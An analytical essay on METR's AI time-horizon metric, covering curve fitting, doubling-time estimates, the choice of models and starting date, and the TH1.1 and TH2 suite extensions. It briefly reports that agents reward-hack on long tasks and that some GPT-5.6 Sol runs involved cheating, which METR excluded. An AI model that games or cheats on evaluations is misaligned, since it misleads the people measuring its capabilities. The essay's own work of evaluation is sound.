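When all agents share a slope, an agent's horizon depends only on its weighted overall score, not on which tasks it passed. This is why *How to game the METR plot* could reproduce the trend from overall scores alone.

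### Letting the data decide how hard tasks are

All the logistic curves above assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on which pupils answered which questions correctly. Kwa and colleagues had taken the logistic curve from this theory but replaced the estimated difficulty of each task with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. This lets METR express ability in minutes and calculate each agent's horizon separately, but METR can't use the agents' results to correct the difficulty scale.

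Nguyen and Fithian first took the shared-slope curve and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), α is the AI model's ability, and f is a spline that can curve but never decreases. All 26 AI models share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. Barry had also tried splines but fitted a separate one to each AI model, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is why those splines did no better than the logistic curve.

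Their second version sets each task's difficulty to f(log₂ t) plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. Tasks of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty, and the difficulties of tasks in the same family can be correlated. Results from repeated attempts at a task can also be correlated, so eight identical results don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties a new task of a given length might have.

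They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two that compare the whole curve with the results and two that test only the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% test counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. In the 80% test, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one.

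Three ways of weighting the tasks brought the number of comparisons to 12. Barry's shared-slope method did better than METR's in 11 of them, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline. Both of their versions had better average scores than this baseline in all 12.

Much of the gain came from the six AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the three curves nearly coincide. The new method therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.6's horizon is closer to eight hours or 12.

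### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so an agent needs little extra ability to progress from two-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 would then take about 0.7 units of extra ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would take 3.3, although the two steps look the same size on METR's chart.

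Horizons in this range are also hard to estimate. A large increase in human time corresponds to only a small increase in difficulty, so a small error in an agent's estimated ability can change its estimated horizon several-fold.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch, but METR's tasks suggest some possible causes. Baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions, so a task that took longer may not have been harder. The stretch also begins around where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. The sudden drop in success rates there suggests that the easiest HCAST tasks are unusually hard for their length. If so, difficulty would jump between the two collections and then rise slowly until it was back in line with human time.

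Errors in the human times could contribute too, since Nguyen and Fithian treat those times as exact. Such errors mix up short and long tasks, which makes any relationship between length and difficulty look weaker. But the times for the longest tasks are probably the least accurate, and f isn't flat for those tasks, so errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Two tests of what a horizon measures

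Nguyen and Fithian use these results to ask when a longer time horizon means a more capable agent. They assume that the tasks are representative, that one number is enough to describe an agent's ability, and that METR has measured human time properly. Even under these assumptions, a time horizon must meet two more conditions.

Predictiveness is how well the time a task takes humans predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. When predictiveness is low, a small difference in success rate can produce a large difference in horizon. For example, agent A could have a three-minute horizon and agent B a 30-minute one, even though B's success rate is only a few percentage points higher on tasks of three to 30 minutes.

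Comparability means that equal increases in the horizon reflect equal gains in ability at different points on the scale. It can fail even when the time humans need for a task predicts success well overall, if difficulty rises quickly with that time in some parts of the scale and slowly in others.

Nguyen and Fithian propose two charts for checking both. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, along with the fitted f and a straight reference line with the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well where f is at least as steep as this line. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between two and 30 minutes.

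The other chart shows how success rates have changed over time for tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The seven curves should be far apart if human time predicts success, and roughly evenly spaced if the horizons are comparable. The curves for four-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly touch, so an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon, whichever task length we use to compare them.

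Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AI models' abilities, the α values, directly. Since abilities have no natural unit, Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did.

METR's straight-line assumption makes an agent's horizon depend on its results across the whole suite, just as its estimated ability does. The flat stretch is short enough that ignoring it hardly affects the overall result, and it matters only when someone converts ability into minutes. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI models' ability but give the wrong number of minutes for models in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian think that if f isn't straight, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons,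 though they would still be valuable.

### What the curve does to the doubling time

Barry's alternative curves lengthen the doubling time somewhat, because they lower the horizons of the strongest models most. The largest reduction, 35%, is equivalent to 0.6 of a doubling. If that reduction applied only to Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about 5% longer on a trend line starting at GPT-2, 9% longer on one starting at GPT-4 and 21% longer on one starting at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The long-run trend therefore depends fairly little on the choice of curve. It stayed exponential even with the deliberately silly curve in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*.

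The flat stretch is a greater concern for the trend since 2023, because that trend starts with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes falls within the stretch. If METR's estimate of that horizon is off by a factor of two, the doubling time on a line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is 12% too long or 15% too short, depending on the direction of the error. A line from GPT-2 has both ends outside the stretch.

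If difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time tasks take humans, steady progress in ability won't produce a steady doubling time. Correctly measured horizons would rise quickly while models crossed the flat stretch and more slowly afterward. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than a day could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. Horizons could then seem to accelerate or stall even if the pace of AI progress didn't change, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show why.

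The choice between individual slopes and a shared one also affects whether reliability appears to keep up. If β is the same for all models, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so both must double at the same pace. With individual slopes, the two doubled at nearly the same pace in the original paper, but not among recent models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, METR's method gives about 3.6 doublings of the 50% horizon but only 2.2 of the 80% horizon, which rose from 15 to about 70 minutes. With a shared slope, both would have doubled about three times. Since the shared slope predicts new results better, much of the apparent gap in reliability probably comes from fitting a separate slope to each model.

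## Fitting the trend across models

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the models' log horizons by minimising the squared vertical distances between them and the line. The line's slope gives the doubling time and depends on which models METR includes, how far back the line starts, and whether progress follows a straight line on this scale.

### Which models go into the line

METR fits the trend only to models that were state of the art when they came out, because it wants to know how fast the best AI is improving. By METR's count, 17 of the 33 models it measured on the original task suite (TH1) met this criterion, as did 11 of the 14 on the enlarged one (TH1.1).

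This rule favours models whose horizons METR happens to overestimate, because they are more likely to set records. Suppose three models with the same true horizon come out in the same month, and METR's errors on individual models are typically a factor of 1.25. The highest of the three measurements will be about 20% too high on average. The doubling time wouldn't change if every record were inflated equally, but recent records are probably more inflated because they had more competition. METR has only three models from before 2023, whereas it published horizons for more than a dozen in 2025. If METR had overestimated only Claude Opus 4.5, by 20%, correcting this would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 158 days on a line from GPT-4, and from 113 to 127 days on a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Errors that all models share, such as those from a suite with unusually easy tasks, don't add to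 this bias.

*How to game the METR plot* claims that METR only adds models it expects to push the frontier, and that this helps make the trend almost automatic. But METR has also published horizons for open models that were well behind the best, such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's choices also don't determine when a better model comes out.

METR also doesn't measure every model. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. If METR skips a record-setting model and measures an equally good one three months later, the point moves by three months, which matters little on a line covering several years. A more serious problem is that METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, and it considers any above 16 hours unreliable. This makes the strongest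 models the hardest to place on the chart, which could hide an acceleration at the end of the trend.

OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues ran two later models that OpenAI describes as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, these early points on the trend are too high.

Release dates can also distort the doubling time, because developers finish models before releasing them and the delay can vary. If it fell from eight months for GPT-4 to two months for Opus 4.5, the two models were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, and the doubling time between them would be 179 days instead of 151. Kwa and colleagues found the trend largely unchanged when they used estimated training dates, but their data covered six years, over which a few months matter less.

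### How much the starting date matters

On TH1.1, METR gets a much shorter doubling time if it leaves out older models. The line from 2019 uses TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't remeasure. The last column shows when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) if it grew at each pace from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
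|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The choice of starting date moves the forecast by 17 months, more than most of METR's choices about how to score tasks or fit the success curves.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196. However, METR calculates this interval by resampling tasks, families and attempts, so it doesn't measure how much the slope depends on which models are included. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate.

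A line through a few models released close together is very sensitive to errors in their horizons. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months and each horizon has an independent error of about half a doubling. With twelve models spread evenly over six years, the measured doubling time will usually be between 6.4 and 7.7 months. With seven models spread over one year, it could easily be from 4 to 21 months.

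Estimates of the doubling time in 2024 vary widely. METR's early analysis without the short tasks gave about three months, and Kwa and colleagues later got 143 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days, compared with 135 days for 2025 up to August and 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 was therefore perhaps 50% faster than before, but without the very large jumps that some had expected from bigger training runs.

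### Did progress speed up?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues already saw signs of an acceleration. OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend and recommended a formal test for a change in slope once more models were available.

In the newer data, progress was slow until mid-2024 and then sped up. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, or half a doubling in 14 months. It then doubled six times in the 18 months to Opus 4.5, about once every 93 days. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period that a line starting in 2023 includes. If progress normally alternates between slow and fast periods, the pace since 2024 is a poor guide to the future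 because it is measured from the start of a fast one.

Kwa and colleagues' broader explanation, that developers were training models to carry out long sequences of actions, fits the timing of the burst better than another possible cause, the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the burst had begun. On the original suite, the horizon rose from nine minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 18 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and 29 minutes for its successor in October. The horizon therefore doubled every 98 days over this period, though neither Claude model was a reasoning model.

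If the cause is reinforcement learning, the fast pace may not last. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of training costs, but they can't once it makes up a large share. The time horizon would then continue to grow from its higher level, but at roughly its earlier pace.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that both accelerations could come from the tests. METR's suite combines the SWAA tasks with the much longer HCAST tasks. Each HCAST task requires many small steps, so a slight improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the task. Steady progress would then look faster once models had mastered SWAA and moved on to HCAST. Similarly, the benchmarks in the Epoch index since 2024 focus more on maths, coding and multi-step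 reasoning, which are the strengths of newer models. Lewis calls the evidence for this part of the argument far from conclusive.

The join between the SWAA and HCAST tasks can't explain why horizons on METR's chart grew so much faster from mid-2024 than in the year before. Models from GPT-4 onwards pass nearly all the SWAA tasks, so both periods fall on the HCAST side of the join. The join could, however, make progress before GPT-4 look slower than progress after it.

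Other features of the measurement may exaggerate the burst. In 2024, models crossed most of the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, and METR may have overstated the lengths of the longest tasks, which affects the most recent models. Still, a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 lies entirely above the flat stretch and has a doubling time of 113 days.

Predictions test a trend better than a line fitted afterwards. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend would give a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the recent pace was faster. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6's release date gives 6.9 hours with a doubling time of 196 days and 9.4 hours with a doubling time of 89 days. METR's estimate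 was above both, but its wide confidence interval includes them.

Progress inside Anthropic appears to have accelerated further since then. METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

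Progress has probably been faster since 2023 than before, and a doubling time of 131 days is a better-supported estimate of the recent pace than 89 days. The data can't show whether the trend steepened once or is still getting steeper.

### Exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves

A straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons is an exponential curve in hours. Kwa and colleagues compared it with a linear curve, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Both alternatives fitted badly. For example, a straight line in minutes from GPT-2 to o3 would overestimate GPT-4's horizon, putting it at more than an hour.

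The exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96, meaning that it explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. An R² this high does not rule out a change in the pace of progress. If the pace had doubled halfway through the period, and METR had measured every model perfectly, a single exponential curve would still have had an R² of 0.97.

Kwa and colleagues also considered more flexible curves. A double exponential, in which the growth rate increases over time, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse. A curve that eventually levels off looks like an exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. They thought that with only 12 frontier models, extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve forecasts. This is a reasonable argument for a simple curve, but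 it doesn't show that growth is exactly exponential.

One faster-than-exponential forecast has already failed. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. In August, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In *tdko s shortform*, tdko took this as strong evidence against the curve. METR later estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the forecast. These results rule out a very sharp upward bend in the trend in 2025, but not a milder one.

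### Four curves that fit equally well

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits the trend to the results. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss did both at once with a Bayesian version of item response theory. Moss assumed that average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and tried four curves for how models' ability changes with release date.

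The linear curve corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's 131 days. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well but led to very different forecasts:

| Curve for ability | Growth in horizons | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
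| Power law | Can be faster or slower than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The forecasting group AI Futures has used a 125-year horizon as a threshold for an AI that can automate coding. Excluding the saturating curve, the forecast dates differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon.

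Moss compared the curves by leaving out one result at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing result. This mostly tests whether a curve can fill small gaps in the data. A curve could do this well and still forecast badly, so it is unsurprising that the curves tied. The data did count against growth slower than exponential, which the power-law fit did not support. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the one assumed beforehand.

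Kwa replied in the comments that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but none fitted the visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. Moss didn't try a line with a bend at that point, the natural way to represent a one-time change of pace.

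### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss's claim that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes a typical 30-minute task 80% of the time, an easier one 99% of the time, and one harder by the same amount only 17% of the time. If the three kinds are equally common, the agent passes 65% of 30-minute tasks overall. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it because success can't go above 100%. If the agent instead passed the typical task 50% of the time, it would pass the easier one 95% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time, so its average would still be 50%. The variation therefore affects the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon.

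Moss calculated 80% horizons for a typical task and for the average over all tasks of a given length. The table compares them with METR's figures. Kwa supplied the numbers for the model that was then the newest on Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical task | 21 minutes | About 110 minutes |
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
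| Moss, average over tasks | 48 seconds | 5 minutes |

Kwa objected that METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard, rather than calculating the horizon for a typical task. The variation in difficulty therefore already makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Barry agreed, and Moss conceded that it had been wrong to say METR used the typical task.

Moss's average is much lower than METR's figure, and Barry suspected that the tasks nobody had completed under timed conditions were the reason. Their lengths are guesses, and Moss's method treats errors in those guesses as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. In a Bayesian analysis, Barry measured the variation only on tasks with human timings and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss thought that existing data on human times were too limited to settle the matter, so the answer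 depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

The tenfold claim therefore looks wrong as a criticism of METR's method, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the 80% horizon is. An error shared by all models wouldn't change the doubling time, but it can still push back the date when models are forecast to reach a given horizon. On Moss's linear curve, the 80% horizon averaged over all tasks takes 20 months longer to reach one month than the 80% horizon for a typical task.

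### Comparing AI with human reliability

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures AI against the success rate of METR's human baseliners instead of a fixed 50%, which even people may not reach on very long tasks. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, though its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours.

Write β and h for the AI's slope and 50% horizon, and βₚ and hₚ for those of people. The human-relative horizon t* is the task length at which the two logistic curves cross:

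log t* = (β·log h − βₚ·log hₚ) / (β − βₚ)

As the AI's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and t* goes to infinity. An ordinary 50% horizon goes to infinity only if task length stops affecting the AI's success rate. If AI slopes keep getting shallower, the human-relative horizon should therefore grow faster than exponentially. In the post's comparison, a hyperbolic curve fit this horizon far better than an exponential one, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on a measure that penalises extra parameters. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential fit slightly better, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

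The same denominator makes the measure very unstable. METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours and succeeded about 22% of the time at 16 hours, which implies a slope of 0.37 per doubling. We can keep GPT-5's 50% horizon fixed and change only its slope:

| AI slope per doubling | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.50 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.45 | 16 hours |
| 0.40 | About 400 hours |

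The differences between AI models' slopes seem to be mostly noise, so much of the variation in this horizon probably is too. The post finds only a weak trend in the slopes (R² of about 0.3). It also warns that its preference for a hyperbolic curve depends on which models are included, and that comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

If all AI models shared a slope of 0.58, the human-relative horizon would still grow faster than the 50% horizon, but only exponentially. Its logarithm would rise about 2.8 times as fast (0.58/(0.58 − 0.37)). It would therefore double about every 2.5 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. That is close to the 1.9 months in the post, so most of the faster growth can be explained without a change in how AI is progressing.

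The hyperbolic fit implied that AI would surpass the baseliners at every task length by September 2026, but METR's tasks are too short to test that. If the human success rate at 16 hours were 80%, the predicted date would move to April 2027. This measure won't be much use for judging human-level AI until someone times people who have good reasons to finish tasks of several days.

### Does the axis create the exponential?

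Lewis raises an objection that applies to all these curves. To say that AI capability is growing exponentially, we need a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, just as each degree is the same increase in temperature. Capability has no such scale. Benchmark scores, Epoch's index and time horizons can rank models, but they don't show how much better one is than another.

For time horizons, Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people. Suppose a task of difficulty d takes a person of ability a the time

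t = 10^(d − a)

An AI model of ability A passes half of the tasks of difficulty A, so its 50% horizon is 10^(A − a). If AI ability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon grows by the same factor each year. The exponential trend would then reflect how quickly the time people need rises with task difficulty, and AI progress could be linear.

Some of the evidence fits this formula. People's times on the same task are roughly lognormally distributed, as the formula predicts if ability follows a bell curve. Lewis also cites METR's own engineers, who were about ten times faster than contractors on METR's code. That example is weaker because the contractors' extra time looked more like a fixed delay than a constant multiple.

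Lewis's comparison of Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's corrections, and Opus 4.6, with 719, shows that doubling a model's horizon doesn't make it twice as capable in the ordinary sense. If the horizon measured capability in that sense, one version update would have improved AI by more than all previous research combined. But this doesn't make the horizon meaningless, since any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its previous total. A new chip can add more transistors than its predecessor had, and nobody concludes that transistor counts are meaningless.

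Lewis considers economic value the least bad alternative, since money has equal units and people care about it directly. Twice the horizon might then mean twice the useful work. So far, the link between horizons and useful work seems loose. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a speedup of at most about 20%, with many caveats.

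If Lewis is right, a doubling time still measures how long agents take to go from completing half of the tasks of one length to completing half of the tasks that take people twice as long, among tasks like METR's. We can test a predicted doubling time without agreeing on what capability is. But the doubling time doesn't show whether going from one hour to two was as large an improvement as going from eight hours to 16, so a constant doubling time isn't evidence that AI capability is growing at a constant rate.

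Claims about acceleration need more care, because a gradual change of pace could disappear if we stretched the axis differently. A sudden change, like the one in mid-2024, would appear on any smooth scale. Comparisons of when two models reached the same horizon don't depend on the axis. If the best open model reaches a two-hour horizon eight months after the best closed one, the lag is eight months on every scale that keeps the models in the same order.

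## Extending the suite when models reach its ceiling

METR enlarged its task suite twice in 2026 because the best models could do most of its tasks. Both times, the measured doubling time fell. New tasks can lower it even if AI progress hasn't sped up, because they may be easier or harder for AI than older tasks of the same length.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

The January extension is the best direct test of how much the choice of tasks matters, because METR measured many of the same models on both suites. The extension added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1. Of the revised tasks, 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human completion time and 13 have both. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

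The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
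| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

This matters less than the trend's starting date, but it still makes a difference. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the trend would reach one working month in February 2028 at the old pace and in September 2027 at the new one. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that every way of reworking the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

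The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. With that much overlap, chance alone would normally produce a smaller shift.

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The simultaneous switch from Vivaria to Inspect explains only a small part of the change. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. On that view, neither doubling time is a mistake, because each describes progress on a different mix of software tasks.

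Repairing faulty tasks may also have steepened the trend. METR revised or removed tasks with confusing instructions or scoring errors. A scoring program that rejects correct answers only lowers the scores of models that can solve the task. GPT-4 would have failed a hard task anyway, so fixing the scoring raises GPT-5's horizon but not GPT-4's. Part of the faster progress on TH1.1 could therefore come from correcting these errors, but METR hasn't separated the effect of the repairs from that of the new tasks.

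### How much of the change comes from GPT-4

A line through two models shows where the extra speed comes from. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart, in March 2023 and November 2025. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes between them:

log₂(289/5.4) = 5.74 doublings, or one every 172 days

On TH1.1 it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes:

log₂(320/3.5) = 6.51 doublings, or one every 151 days

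The new suite therefore adds 0.77 doublings. GPT-4's lower horizon accounts for 0.63 of them and Opus 4.5's higher horizon for 0.15 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). If the line ends at GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.5, GPT-4 still accounts for half of the change.

| Line | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 204 days | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
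| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 172 days | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 115 days | 113 days |

The two suites show almost the same growth in time horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, over nine months in 2025. This is partly luck, since the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon far more than Opus 4.5's. METR's fitted doubling time fell by more than the doubling time calculated from GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 alone, partly because the estimates for the models in between changed too.

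The new suite also makes the acceleration since GPT-4 look larger. METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, so lowering GPT-4's horizon moved 0.6 doublings from the years before GPT-4 to the years after. Horizons grew about 20% faster after GPT-4 than before it on TH1, and nearly 50% faster on TH1.1. METR's doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both suites, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well on the new one.

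GPT-4 is a poor reference point for such a comparison because its horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. The estimate probably depends a good deal on which short HCAST tasks METR includes.

Much of the difference between the two suites came from a lower estimate for a model that was almost three years old, yet many people took the January update as news about current AI. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, subtitled "Now 10x/Year", describes the faster growth as the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI, and says the current rate suggests artificial general intelligence within a median of three years. It also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

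### TH1.1 reaches its ceiling

Adding more long tasks made the horizon estimates for the newest models more precise, but only briefly. On TH1.1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, the upper end was 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra called the suite "nearly saturated" and wrote that it had become very hard to tell levels of ability apart.

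Suppose two agents have horizons of 12 and 24 hours, and both have Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.41 per doubling. The first passes 50% of 12-hour tasks and the second passes 60%. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent always passes or always fails each of them, chance in METR's choice of tasks typically moves its score on them by nine percentage points, about as much as the difference between the two agents. The short tasks don't help much in telling the agents apart, because both pass nearly all of them.

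The uncertainty is greater on the high side for the same reason. The suite has many tasks much shorter than 12 hours, so a horizon of two hours would show clearly in the results. But the results would barely distinguish a horizon of 60 hours from one of 30, because METR has no tasks that long. This is how the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol could extend to 11,400 hours when METR excluded the runs with cheating.

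Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and a lucky selection of tasks tends to raise both horizons. To judge whether Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5, a reader can compare how many tasks each passed, even if neither horizon is precise.

METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, together with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. A frontier horizon of 12 hours in early February, doubling every 131 days, would have passed 16 hours around the end of March. TH1.1 came out in January, so by this estimate it could measure the best models for about two months. At the beginning of April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

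### Why METR can't just add longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR has to build new ones as models improve. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold in a year. A suite meant to last a year therefore needs tasks at least seven times as long as the current best model's horizon, and some longer ones to capture models' failures.

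Timing people on such tasks takes a very large amount of skilled work. To halve the nine-point error in the example above, METR would need four times as many long tasks, or 124. Suppose each takes 40 hours, METR wants three successful attempts at each, and half of all attempts fail after taking just as long. That comes to almost 30,000 hours, about 12 times as many as the original paper used.

Testing the agents also usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, during which the task-running software often breaks or the tasks themselves need fixing. When tasks are longer, reviewers have more of the agent's work to check for reward hacking, and there are more places where a task can be faulty.

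Choosing what kind of long task to build is harder, since a hundred short ones strung together don't count. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. Cotra notes that they did these imperfectly, but better than one would expect from their measured horizons. All of these jobs were very well specified. The newest models' horizons would jump if METR filled the top of its suite with compilers, but might hardly grow if it chose projects with vague goals.

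Cotra doubted that METR could create enough new software tasks "from a similar distribution" to measure agents through the end of 2026. Similarity matters because new tasks extend the old trend only if they are as hard for their length as the old ones. January's change came from tasks that METR had already developed under the HCAST project, and week-long tasks are likely to differ from the old ones much more.

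Some people think METR exaggerates the practical difficulty of extending the suite. One contributor reported that making a 20-hour task was fairly easy. An online proposal would spread the work among everyone who publishes a benchmark, who would also report how long skilled people took on the tasks, how good those people were and what their time would cost. Researchers could then combine the results into one large estimate of time horizons.

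Pooling tasks from different groups would ease the shortage, but it could make the doubling time harder to interpret. Groups measure human time differently, and on SWE-bench Verified this probably halved the doubling time. If researchers used METR's tasks for the short end of a pooled suite and other groups' tasks for the long end, any difference in how human time was measured would look like faster or slower progress.

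### The week-long tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's second extension, TH2. It adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites *The Information* for the headline results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

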